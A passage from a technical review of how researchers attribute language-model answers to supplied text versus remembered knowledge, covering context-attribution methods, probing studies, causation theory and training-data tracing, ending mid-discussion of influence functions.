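Knowledge overlap is a problem for all of these methods. Suppose one sentence in the context gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened, and the model answers "1932" with probability 0.95.

If the model doesn't know the year, deleting the sentence might lower the probability from 0.95 to 0.02, which lowers the log-odds by 6.8, from 2.94 to −3.89. If the model also learned the year in training, the probability might fall only to 0.93, which lowers the log-odds by 0.36, from 2.94 to 2.59. Leave-one-out measures the drop in log-probability instead, and gives scores of 3.86 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

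The sentence supports the answer equally well in both cases. Yet an irrelevant sentence might also score about 0.36, because deleting almost any text can change a probability by a percentage point or two. A low score can therefore mean that the passage was irrelevant, or that it was relevant but the model could have answered without it.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a supporting sentence can get a low score if the model already knows the fact and does not rely on the context. However, the score will also be low if such a model does rely on the context, since it could produce the fact from memory once the sentence is removed. Low scores therefore don't show that a statement came from memory, even though a statement drawn from memory should get low scores.

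The altered-number experiment by Abbas, Zia and Windridge suggests that this second situation is common, at least when the text disagrees with the model's memory. Qwen2.5-7B usually followed the changed numbers even when it could recall the originals. Deleting the passages in those cases would have suggested that the model did not need them.

Shapley values do not solve this problem, because they always add up to the difference between the result with all the passages and the result with none. If the model gives "1932" a probability of 0.93 with no passages and about 0.95 with all of them, the Shapley values can only divide up a difference of 0.36 in log-odds.

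A low score can have other causes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of an answer that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age may get no attribution even though it depends on the context, because the model worked it out from its own previous sentence. A high score can also mislead, because ContextCite measures the probability of the exact wording. A passage could score highly for supplying a phrase when the model already knew the fact.

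### Copies in the text and a copy in the weights

A second copy of a fact within the context has a similar effect, and it is easier to study because researchers can delete it. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined long documents such as reports and financial filings. One document gives the share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in past elections (92%) four times, in a chart and in the text on page 7, and in a chart and a sentence on page 34. In the main sample, 19.5% of the questions had at least one such copy outside the location that the dataset lists as the source.

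The researchers took questions that the model had answered correctly and whose answers also appeared elsewhere in the input. They covered the listed location with a grey box and asked again. Across four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, 76% to 94% of the answers stayed correct. When the researchers covered every copy they had found, only 20% to 53% stayed correct. For 41% to 56% of the answers, covering the listed location made no difference but covering all the copies did. The sample was only 25 to 32 answers per model, but the effect was much larger than that of covering an equal area of random text.

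Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on these documents with a small text model. When a fact had no copy, the block of text containing it had an average rank of 2.7. When the fact had a copy, the block's average rank worsened to 13.0 and its score fell to about a third of what it was without one. The copies together got about as much credit as a single source would have, so the method had split the credit among them.

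Deleting the whole context helps distinguish a copy of the information in the supplied text from a copy in the model's weights. The table continues the bridge example with made-up probabilities.

| Full text | Without the sentence | Without any text | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 | The model needed the sentence |
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 | Another sentence contains the same fact |
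| 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 | The model could answer from memory, or the answer is easy to guess |

In the second case, one can find the other copy and delete both. In the third, the remaining copy is in the model's weights, so deleting text from the prompt cannot remove it. The numbers show that the model could have answered without the text, but not whether it did.

### Teaching models the facts first

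Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, controlled what the models knew so they could test attribution methods when that knowledge overlapped with the context. They started with 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity and gave each one a context of six passages, three from a collection of texts on which they would later train the models and three from a collection they held back. GPT-4o rated candidate passages for relevance, and the researchers kept the highest-rated ones from each collection. They shuffled the six passages and had GPT-4o join them into one continuous document, with labels showing where each passage came from.

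They then fine-tuned (trained further) three open models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B, on the first collection. When the models answered the questions without any context, fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% and Qwen3 8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%. This let the researchers run the same attribution method on the same passages before and after a model had learned the material.

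The tests covered ContextCite, AttriBoT and two other methods. TracLLM repeatedly splits the context in half and keeps the most influential pieces. TokenShapley compares the model's internal representations of the answer with those of the passages, then divides the credit using a form of Shapley value.

For each question, they compared a method's rankings of the six passages before and after fine-tuning. They used rank-biased overlap, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. At the setting they chose, half the score depends on whether the same passage is first in both rankings, a quarter on how much the top two passages overlap, and so on.

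| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Agreement was low in every case. Two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.33 on average, so some methods hardly did better than chance at reproducing their own earlier rankings.

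After fine-tuning, the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which all work with the probability of the answer, also shifted lower, while TokenShapley's barely changed. This is the pattern we would expect from the bridge example, and it is probably the study's most direct evidence that learning a fact lowers the scores of the passages that contain it.

In the last test, the researchers tried to use the scores to tell the two kinds of passage apart. They used only questions that a model answered correctly without context after fine-tuning but not before. A rule labeled each passage "in-context" or "in-weight" based on its score. The passages were split evenly between the two kinds, so random labels would be right half the time. The best result was 0.52, for TokenShapley on Llama.

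### Why the usual tests miss the problem

Researchers usually judge an attribution method by two measures that Cohen-Wang and colleagues adopted. The first is how far the log-probability of the answer falls when the highest-scoring passages are deleted. For the second, the linear datamodeling score, researchers delete random sets of passages and add up the scores of the passages that remain each time. They then compare the ranking of these totals with the ranking of the answer's actual probabilities.

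Both measures test whether a method can predict how deleting text affects one particular model's answer. In the example, a method that gives the sentence 0.36 correctly predicts that deleting it makes little difference, so it gets full marks. Neither measure tests why the difference was small. In tests by Trinh and colleagues, ContextCite reached a datamodeling score of 0.97 out of a possible 1 with Llama 3 8B on questions about Wikipedia articles. Even a score this high does not show that ContextCite can separate memory from supplied text.

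Trinh and colleagues suggest measuring accuracy as well as probability. They gave the original models only the highest-ranked passage, and then everything except that passage. For Qwen3 32B, the passage ContextCite ranked highest recovered 57% of the accuracy that the full context had added, but deleting it lost only 7%. The model had not yet trained on any of this information, so the other passages evidently contained much of it too.

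TracLLM did best on this measure in seven of nine comparisons, possibly because it also scores a piece of text by adding it to an empty context. With two copies of a fact, each would raise the probability from 0.02 to 0.95 on its own and get full credit. But adding text to an empty context does not help when the model remembers the fact, because the probability is already 0.93 without the text.

### How far the experiment goes

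The study gives good reason not to treat attribution scores as evidence of where an answer came from, but several features of its design limit what else we can conclude.

The experiment uses fine-tuning as a substitute for pretraining, but the two differ. The models trained for three epochs on the same collection that supplied half of their passages, whereas a fact learned in pretraining usually appears in many documents and wordings. Trinh and colleagues chose fine-tuning because the models' original training data is not public, so they had no other way to know what the models had learned. At one point they also describe the questions and answers as drawn from the training set. If the fine-tuning included those questions and answers, the models may have learned some answers without learning much from the passages.

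The changes in ranking are hard to interpret without a control. Fine-tuning alters a model in many ways, and rankings may be unstable anyway when several passages have similar scores. Yuan and colleagues found ContextCite's rankings only moderately stable when they changed only the number of deletions, from 64 to 128. A useful control would be to fine-tune the same models on unrelated text and measure how much the rankings change. Trinh and colleagues report no such control, so some of the disagreement in their table could be noise.

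They also devised the labelling rules, since none of the four methods produces such labels. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a passage counts as "in-context" if its share of the total score is at least the average, one sixth. This discards the size of the scores. A passage with 6.8 units out of 7 gets the same label as one with 0.36 out of 0.37, although the difference between 6.8 and 0.36 is the main clue to whether the model needed the text. If one passage dominates, the rule labels it "in-context" and the other five "in-weight", so at most four of the six labels can be right.

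The rule for ContextCite and TracLLM does use the probability of answering without any context, $p_\emptyset$. It divides each positive score by the highest one to get a relative score $r$, and labels the passage "in-context" if $r \geq p_\emptyset(1 - r)$, or equivalently

$$r \geq \frac{p_\emptyset}{1 + p_\emptyset}$$

The top passage has $r = 1$ and always passes, even if the model could have answered perfectly well from memory.

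A better rule might not have helped, because Trinh and colleagues also tried every possible cut-off on the two smaller models, and the results stayed close to chance. A more basic difficulty is that the labels record which collection a passage came from, not whether it influenced the answer. The test used only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer with no context, so the model may not have needed any of the six passages. In that case, a method that measured influence perfectly could give all six low scores and still fail to sort them. The near-chance result shows that influence is a poor guide to whether a passage was in the training data, not that the methods measured influence wrongly.

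### When either source would have been enough

Trinh and colleagues assume that a faithful method should rank a passage the same whether or not the model has learned its content, because a passage that contributes to the answer "still contributes". But if a passage's contribution is defined as the effect of deleting it, the passage should contribute less once the model has learned its content, because the model needs it less. The disagreement is about what it means to cause an answer, and philosophers have long argued about cases with the same structure.

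The usual starting point is the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a standard example in which the test fails. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Suzy's throw clearly broke the bottle, even though it would have broken without her throw. Philosophers call this preemption. In symmetrical overdetermination, two or more processes all run to completion, as when several assassins shoot a victim at the same moment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), the philosopher David Lewis thought such cases were a poor test for theories of causation because people have no clear judgements about them.

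Halpern's definition lets us hold other facts fixed as they actually were when we test whether Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle does not break, so her throw is a cause.

We can apply this to a language model by imagining that it has two routes to the answer "1932", copying it from the text or recalling it from the weights. This is a simplification, since a real network adds many partial contributions to each token's score.

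- If copying supplied the answer and recall stayed inactive, then holding recall inactive and deleting the sentence would remove the answer. The sentence was the cause.
- If recall supplied the answer and copying stayed inactive, the fact in the weights was the cause, and the sentence only happened to agree with it.
- If both routes were active and each was strong enough alone, removing either one would leave the answer in place.

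Deleting text could produce the same fall, from 0.95 to 0.93, in all three cases. In the first two, there is a right answer about which source the model used, but deletion can't reveal it. In the third, the answer depends on how we define a cause.

Published definitions differ on this third case. The usual example is a forest fire that either a lightning strike or an arsonist's match would have been enough to start. *What caused what?* (2017) explains that the lightning and the match are each a cause under Halpern and Pearl's earlier definitions, but only the two together are a cause under Halpern's modified definition. Under the paper's own theory, either the lightning or the match is the cause, but it is indeterminate which.

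Another approach gives each source a degree of responsibility for the answer. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a cause's degree of responsibility as $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have to change before any one vote was decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. If two sources are each sufficient for the answer, $N$ is 1 and each source has a responsibility of 1/2.

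Shapley values give nearly the same split if we treat memory as a source alongside the text. Calculating them requires four probabilities, which again come from the bridge example.

| | Fact not in the weights | Fact in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence absent | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| Sentence present | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The sentence adds 0.93 if the model doesn't know the year and 0.02 if it does, an average of 0.475. The remembered fact adds 0.91 without the sentence and nothing with it, an average of 0.455. But filling in the left-hand column requires a copy of the model that never learned the fact. Trinh and colleagues had something close to such a copy in their original models, because they added the facts themselves. For a fact learned in pretraining, researchers would have to retrain the model without it or find a way to remove it.

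Even with all four numbers, the split describes what would have happened under different conditions, not what happened when the model gave its answer. Yuan and colleagues make the same point about two copies of a fact in one document. Covering one copy shows whether the answer depended on that copy, and covering both shows whether it depended on the fact at all, but neither test shows which copy the model used.

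Lewis's later definition covers events that happen only with some probability, so it fits language models fairly well. It counts an event as a cause if the outcome would have been much less likely without it. By this test, the sentence did not cause the answer "1932", because removing it lowers the answer's probability only from 0.95 to 0.93. The remembered fact did not cause it either, because the probability stays at 0.95 without the fact. Without both, the probability drops to 0.02. Lewis also counted causes that work through a chain of intermediate events, so a sentence that failed this direct test could still qualify if the model had copied from it.

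Finding such a chain requires looking inside the network while it produces the answer. Probes are one attempt at this, and they give a result even when memory and context were each sufficient to produce the answer. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) report that their probe labelled 87.1% of such answers as contextual.

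## Whether the source can be read from the model's internal activity

A probe can distinguish memory from supplied text only if recalling a fact and copying it produce different activity inside the network. There is good evidence that they often do, but most of it comes from prompts that contradict the model's memory or from facts that only one source could supply.

### Where the two sources meet

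Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token in its input, and every layer adds to that vector. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, describe what one layer does to a token's vector as a simple sum:

$$v_{\text{after}} = v_{\text{before}} + A + F$$

Here $A$ comes from the layer's attention heads, which can copy a name from elsewhere in the input. $F$ comes from the layer's feed-forward block, which works on one token's vector at a time and can add only what its weights associate with that vector, such as facts about France at the word "France". After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

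Models use attention to recall remembered facts as well as to read supplied text, so attention alone doesn't reveal the source of an answer. Jin and colleagues gave two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome" followed by a question about the capital of France. They then disabled parts of the network to see how the answer changed. The early feed-forward blocks mattered a lot, probably because they add related facts to the vectors for words like "France". In later layers, attention heads carried information about a city to the final token. When GPT-2 XL answered "Paris", stopping the final token from attending to "Rome" made that answer more likely, and stopping it from attending to "France" in the false statement made it less likely. The model was therefore retrieving a remembered fact by attending to a word in the supplied text.

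The model adds the outputs of its attention heads and other components into one vector. If one head adds a push towards "Paris" that it copied from a passage and another adds a similar push from memory, the final vector points more strongly towards "Paris" but does not preserve how much each head contributed. However, heads may also add information that has no effect on the chosen word, and a probe might use this information to detect the source.

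To find where in the network the two answers separate, Fouilhé and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the vector after each layer into next-token probabilities as if that layer were the last. In every model family they tested, a clear gap between the supplied capital and the remembered one appeared only in the second half of the network. A probe on an early layer might therefore detect that both answers are available, but probably not which one the model will give.

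### Memory heads and context heads

Jin and colleagues scored each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads by how much more the remembered answer depended on it than the supplied answer did, and called the top 5% (60 heads) memory heads. They found context heads the same way, with the two answers reversed. As a check, they converted each head's output into a word and counted how often it was the remembered or the supplied capital. The counts differed markedly between the two groups. The heads that most affected the answers were mostly in the middle and later layers.

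Disabling heads gave stronger evidence. The researchers used a more careful causal test to choose which heads to disable. Removing one group raised the average share of remembered answers in eight models from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing another raised the share of supplied answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. Heads they had found using questions about capitals also affected answers about languages, countries and continents. If each head's role were fixed, one could find the source of an answer by checking which group had contributed more to it.

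### Heads that switch roles

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the roles of a model's parts depend on the prompt. They built a set of questions about facts such as capitals and book authors, which Fouilhé and colleagues later used under the name ParaConflict. Each question came with no false claim, one false sentence, or a coherent paragraph supporting the false claim. They disabled parts of a small Gemma model from Google and measured the probabilities it assigned to the true and false capitals.

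Removing a component that always favours the supplied text should make the remembered answer more likely in all three versions. None of the model's 26 layers had this effect when removed whole, but one feed-forward block and six attention blocks did when removed on their own.

The table shows the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false capital after a single false sentence. The changes are in percentage points.

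| Head removed | False capital, one sentence | False capital, paragraph | True capital, one sentence | True capital, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +18 | +4 | −3 | −3 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +16 | +8 | −4 | −4 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +13 | −17 | −8 | +9 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +11 | −13 | −3 | +7 |

With the paragraph, removing either of the last two heads had the opposite effect. Li and colleagues call all four "context heads", but removing them in the single-sentence test helped the supplied answer, so under Jin and colleagues' definition they would be memory heads in that test.

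Li and colleagues explain this with a two-layer transformer that has one head per layer. It does two tasks, recalling the fact that goes with a subject and repeating the word that followed an earlier trigger word. They prove that the second head can do both. When a prompt calls for both at once, the model gives the remembered answer if

$$e^{C_1} C_3 < e^{C_2} C_4$$

and the copied one otherwise. Here $C_1$ and $C_3$ set how strongly the second head attends to the word to copy and outputs it, and $C_2$ and $C_4$ do the same for the stored fact. Copying also needs the first head. If the researchers remove that head, the second one stops copying and recalls facts instead.

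The proof concerns a very small network, but it shows why a head's role can depend on what earlier layers pass to it. It also suggests why the effects of removing heads aren't additive. With the coherent paragraph, removing the most helpful component raised the probability of the true answer from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing ten raised it only to 0.14. A list of memory heads identified with one kind of prompt is therefore unreliable for determining where the answer to another prompt came from.

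### Coexistence or suppression

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models*, reached a simpler conclusion by tracing names through the network. Their probe tests whether a layer's vectors contain information about any name the researchers choose, whereas an ordinary probe can detect only the properties it was trained on. Special tokens mark the chosen name, and a small trainable addition to the model (a rank-8 LoRA update) processes those tokens.

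The model used different sets of attention heads to move remembered names and supplied names between tokens. Names competed for attention only with other names from the same source. When the two sources conflicted, traces of both remained across the layers. Brink, Boer and Ulmer take this to mean that the two signals coexist without directly suppressing each other.

This can be reconciled with role-switching. Zhao, Yang and colleagues tracked what information heads carry, while Li and colleagues measured how the answer changes when a head is removed. Removing a head also changes the input to every later head, so the effect on the answer can reverse even if the removed head carries the same information in both cases.

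*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026), which compares entities named in words with entities shown in images, is harder to fit with the idea of coexistence. The researchers stopped an entity's tokens from attending to the retrieved text, from the first layer up to a chosen cutoff. For entities named in words, this shifted the answers strongly towards memory. A further analysis separated the direct effect of attention from its effect on later feed-forward blocks, and indicated that attention to the text had been suppressing recall in those blocks. Entities shown in images were less affected.

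A suppressed signal can still be detectable, so both findings may be right. How strongly the text suppresses recall matters most when the text and memory agree. If reading the text largely suppresses recall, the text is usually the cause of the answer, but if both signals stay strong, the answer has two sufficient causes, as in the forest fire example.

### Probes trained on contradictions

A probe can be trained without a complete account of the mechanism, as long as its examples have reliable labels. Conflicts between the supplied text and the model's memory are an easy way to get them. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024), Tighidet, Mei and colleagues gave models false statements such as "Brazil is located in Europe" and had them complete the same sentence. They counted "Europe" as coming from the text and "South America" as coming from memory. They then trained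 a linear classifier on the activations and found that the middle layers were especially informative. In *That’s Deprecated!* (2025), Churchwell, Hermon and colleagues apply the idea of detecting conflicts to models that write code.

Every training example contains a contradiction, which is a weakness. A classifier could learn to detect signs of a model accepting or rejecting a false claim, which would be useless when an ordinary passage agrees with the model's remembered knowledge.

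### How AttriWiki leaves only one source

For *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer built AttriWiki, a dataset that avoids contradictions because each name in it is available from either the text or the model's memory, but not both.

1. They collected passages from 20,000 Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o mini pick up to three names from each. A passage on the Battle of Evesham, for example, mentions King Henry III.
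2. They tested whether the model could produce the name without seeing it, using a dialogue, a direct question, and the passage cut off just before the name. If any of the three worked, the name counted as known.
3. For a known name, GPT-4o mini removed every mention from the passage, so the model had to recall it.
4. For an unknown name, the mentions stayed in, so the model had to copy it. GPT-4o mini removed a different name, so that a missing name would not give away the label.
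5. GPT-4o mini added an unfinished sentence, such as "The [description] is called", for the model to complete. The researchers recorded the vectors from every layer at the first token of the answer and at the last token of the name.

This produced 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models. The main probe takes a weighted average of the layers and converts it into a probability $p$ that the name came from memory:

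$$\bar{\mathbf{h}} = \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell \mathbf{h}_\ell, \qquad p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \bar{\mathbf{h}} + b)$$

The layer weights $\alpha_\ell$, the direction $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ are learned in training. The function $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers tested the probe on articles that were not in its training data. They also trained classifiers on the passages alone, to check whether the wording was enough to predict the label. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages performance on the two labels. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5.

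| Model | Best text-only classifier | Linear probe, first answer token | Linear probe, last token of name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.663 | 0.919 | 0.948 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.667 | 0.922 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.675 | 0.912 | 0.935 |

The wording gave some clues to the label, since words like "countries" and "nationalities" were more common in the memory examples and phrases like "born in" were more common in the text examples. But the probe did far better than these clues allow, so the activations contain much more information about the label than the passages do. Replacing the linear classifier with a small neural network raised the score only slightly, to at most 0.961.

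The probe also worked on questions from other datasets without retraining. On SQuAD questions that the model could answer only with the passage, it labelled 91.8% to 99.6% of answers correctly. On WebQuestions, whose factual questions come without passages, it labelled 95.5% to 99.6% correctly. It had never seen conflicts like those of Tighidet and colleagues, but it scored 0.771 to 0.806 on them, compared with 0.640 to 0.757 for their own probe. It did poorly on some subjects, particularly corporate facts such as who owns a product, which were nearly absent from its training data.

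### Errors when the model uses the wrong source

Brink and colleagues report that errors rise by up to 70% when a model answers from the wrong source. They measured this as relative risk, the error rate with the wrong source divided by the error rate with the right one. For a model that is wrong 20% of the time with the right source, a 70% increase would mean an error rate of 34%, not 90%.

Errors increased most when the model knew the answer but the probe indicated that it had relied on an irrelevant passage in its prompt. When the model needed the passage but the probe indicated memory, errors rose by only about 30%. These are associations, and a confusing question could both push a model towards the wrong source and make it answer wrongly. Any mistakes by the probe also affect the comparison. Many answers were wrong even when the model had used the right source.

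### What else the probe might detect

In AttriWiki, every memory example involves a name that the model can recall from training and that is missing from the passage, while every text example involves a name that the model can't recall and that appears in the passage. A probe could therefore score well by detecting whether the name is familiar, or whether it appears in the prompt, without detecting which source the model used. The main transfer tests don't rule this out, because all the SQuAD questions came with a passage containing the answer and none of the WebQuestions items did.

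Brink and colleagues ran three further tests on SQuAD questions to look for such shortcuts.

- When they paired known facts with unrelated passages, the probe still labelled 92% of the answers as coming from memory. It was not just detecting that the prompt contained a passage.
- When they paired known facts with the passages that state them, it labelled 87.1% as coming from the text. It was not just detecting that the model knew the fact.
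- When an unrelated passage happened to contain the exact words of the answer, the linear probe's accuracy for Llama fell to 72.4%. The small neural network fell to 54.1%, close to chance, so it had apparently learned to look for repeated words.

These tests rule out the simplest shortcuts, but the probe may still be detecting whether the prompt supports the answer the model is about to give, rather than whether the model used the prompt. The two are equivalent when a fact has only one source. They are nearly equivalent when the prompt conflicts with memory, because the prompt supports the answer only if the model follows the false statement. The prompt can support an answer that the model took from memory only when both contain the same fact, and AttriWiki excludes those cases from the training data by design.

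For the same reason, nobody can say whether the 87.1% figure is right. The researchers had no independent evidence of which source the model used for those answers. The repeated-words test has a similar problem. If an unrelated passage contains the answer, the model might copy it from there, so some of the probe's apparent mistakes could be correct.

The memory examples aren't purely from memory either. Even with King Henry III's name removed, the passage about Evesham still describes the battle and indicates which fact to recall. The label identifies only the source of the name, and leaves out whatever else helped the model produce it.

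### One score for two contributions

A probability of 0.87 from this probe means that it is fairly confident the name came from memory. It does not mean that memory contributed 87% of the answer. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, prove that no single score of this kind can give both contributions. Suppose the text contributes an amount $c$ along one direction of the vector, and memory contributes $p$ along a perpendicular one. A probe that measures a single direction gets

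$$\alpha = ac + bp$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on how the probe's direction lines up with the other two. Many pairs of $c$ and $p$ produce the same $\alpha$. With $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, a text contribution of 0.9 and a memory contribution of 0.8 give a score of 0.1. So do a text contribution of 0.1 and no memory at all. The linear probe for AttriWiki also reduces the vector to one number, so it has the same limitation, even if the vector itself contains enough information to separate the two.

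Islam and colleagues measure two directions instead. They gave each model the same question and passage with instructions to use only the passage, only its memory, or both. By transplanting activations between these runs, they learned one direction that moves the model towards the passage's answer and another that moves it towards the remembered one. The text's share of a token is then

$$\alpha^c = \frac{|c|}{|c| + |p|}$$

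and memory gets the rest. When Llama 3.1 8B explained its answers, the text's share was usually higher at the start, and memory then gained a slight lead. In two sets of RAG answers with human-marked hallucinations, memory led by much more in answers that contained invented material.

Two directions are closer to what a record of sources would need, but the proof shows only that one is too few, not that the two learned directions measure memory and text. The researchers report that two directions account for almost all the variation among the answer vectors, but that variation can have any cause. *GRIP* attributes the dominant directions mainly to features of the question. When the passage and memory agree, both instructions lead to the same answer, so those examples can't be used to tell the directions apart. The size of a vector's component along a direction also doesn't measure its effect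 on the answer.

### When text and memory agree

The few results on overlapping facts conflict. In one experiment, Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL a statement with the true capital and another with a false capital, and the model answered with the true capital 97.6% of the time. It copied "Paris" from the true statement, whereas with only the false statement in the prompt, it had collected "Paris" from the vector for "France".

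This is good evidence that a model can copy a fact it also remembers. But memory probably still influenced which word it copied, because something led the model to choose the true statement over the false one. Labelling the answer as only copied or only remembered would therefore leave out part of how the model produced it. The model might process an ordinary passage, with no competing false statement, differently.

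Zhao, Yang and colleagues found that when several sources agree, their knowledge gradually accumulates across the model's layers, and the amount accumulated determines how much it influences the answer. On this account, both sources contribute. Islam and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memory when the sources agree, while the AttriWiki probe mostly identifies the supplied text as the source.

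The last two results may differ because they come from different kinds of questions. A SQuAD passage contains the answer word for word, which makes copying easy. Islam and colleagues' conclusion is based partly on comparing sets of altered facts with sets of commonsense questions, whose passages often give only a hint. A model could well copy in one setting and recall in the other. One of the methods could also be wrong, but there is no way to tell without knowing which source the model used when a fact was both in the passage and in its memory.

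### Access and coverage

All of these methods use a model's internal vectors, which in practice requires having its weights. A company that uses a model through its developer's online service normally receives only text, so it can't run such a probe unless the developer provides one.

Probing an open model takes little money or computing time. Adding Qwen2.5 7B to AttriWiki cost $2.33 in GPT-4o mini usage, and each model requires up to about 10 hours on one graphics processor. The probe itself trains in under a minute and adds almost no computation when the model generates an answer. But each model needs its own probe, and usually a new one after further training. Brink and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

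The probe also labels one name at a time, and its creators acknowledge that it works poorly on text with no clear name to label. They excluded numbers and most dates from the training data. The most interesting fact in the Boeing 717 answer was the capacity of 117 passengers, and AttriWiki doesn't show how well the probe would work on a figure like that.

### An experiment on overlapping facts

To find out whether the source can still be read from the model's internal activity when a fact is in both its memory and the supplied text, researchers need an independent test of which source the model used. Deleting the passage can't provide that test, because a model that copied the fact could still recall it from memory afterwards. Researchers could instead change the content of one source while keeping the other fixed.

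1. Invent facts, such as the opening years of fictional bridges. Train one copy of an open model on half of them and a second copy on the other half, in many wordings and with different numbers of repetitions. Each fact is then in one copy's weights and not the other's, and both copies have had similar training.
2. Ask both copies about every bridge, with and without a sentence that gives the year. Train the probe only on cases in which one source has the year, and keep the overlapping cases for the test.
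3. Take a case in which the sentence and the weights both give 1932. Run the prompt again with 1947 in the sentence, and transplant what attention collects from that sentence into the original run, with recall frozen as it was. If the answer changes to 1947, the model was relying on the sentence.
4. Test memory in the same way, by transplanting the activity at the bridge's name from another copy of the model that learned 1951.
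5. Compare the probe's scores with the results of the transplants.

If the probe indicates the text whenever the sentence is present, even where the transplants show that the answer came mainly from memory, then it detects which information is available to the model, not which information the model used. If its scores follow the transplant results, the signal can still distinguish the sources when they overlap. The number of repetitions provides a further check, because memory should have more influence as a fact becomes more familiar, even though the prompt stays the same. The transplants will probably often shift the probabilities only partway, and those cases would test whether a method with two directions can measure how much each source contributed.

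The hardest part is freezing recall without disturbing copying, because the same attention head may do both. Small networks like those Kim and colleagues trained on invented biographies would be the easiest place to start, because researchers control every fact and can examine every head.

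## Whether remembered content can be traced to training documents

Suppose a probe shows that GPT-4o recalled the Boeing 717's capacity of 117 passengers from memory. We still wouldn't know which training documents the figure came from, because the model's memory covers everything it learned from billions of them.

Remembered content can in principle be traced to training documents. A model's weights start out as random numbers, so whatever it remembers about the 717 came from training, and the developer usually still has the training text. Worledge and colleagues describe a test in which a document is removed, the model is retrained, and the question is asked again, which would show whether that document mattered. But retraining a large model for every document would be too expensive, so researchers instead search the training data for matching text, estimate what retraining would do, or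 design models that keep track of their sources.

### Searching for matching text

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the training data of its OLMo models, so anyone can search it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches this data for each answer. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) from every stage of training.

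1. The tool finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence or cut a word in half.
2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches. It multiplies together how common each token is in the training data and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, about 23 for an answer of 458 tokens.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
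4. It merges overlapping stretches and ranks the documents with BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, by how well their words match the question and answer.

The search is fast because Ai2 sorted every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it. Finding a phrase then takes a few dozen steps instead of a scan of the whole collection. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took 4.46 seconds on average.

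In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found those words in the training data. The model could have learned the fact from one of the matching pages, or from a page with different wording, which the tool can't find. Zucchet and colleagues showed, using biographies, that a model can store a fact in a form that doesn't depend on any particular sentence. A common phrase may also match pages that had no noticeable effect on the model. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matches as causes of the answer, or even as citations that support it, since a page might contain the matching words only because its writer disputes them.

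Reliance on exact wording matters most for text that models tend to adapt, such as computer code. In preliminary tests for *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), the researchers renamed variables and functions in code and then searched for the original. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method on a measure of how high each method ranked the true source. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that occur in many files.

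### Influence functions

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate a document's effect on the model instead of looking for shared words. Let $f$ be the log-probability of an answer, $\theta$ the model's weights and $L(z,\theta)$ the model's prediction error on training document $z$. The influence of $z$ on the answer is

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

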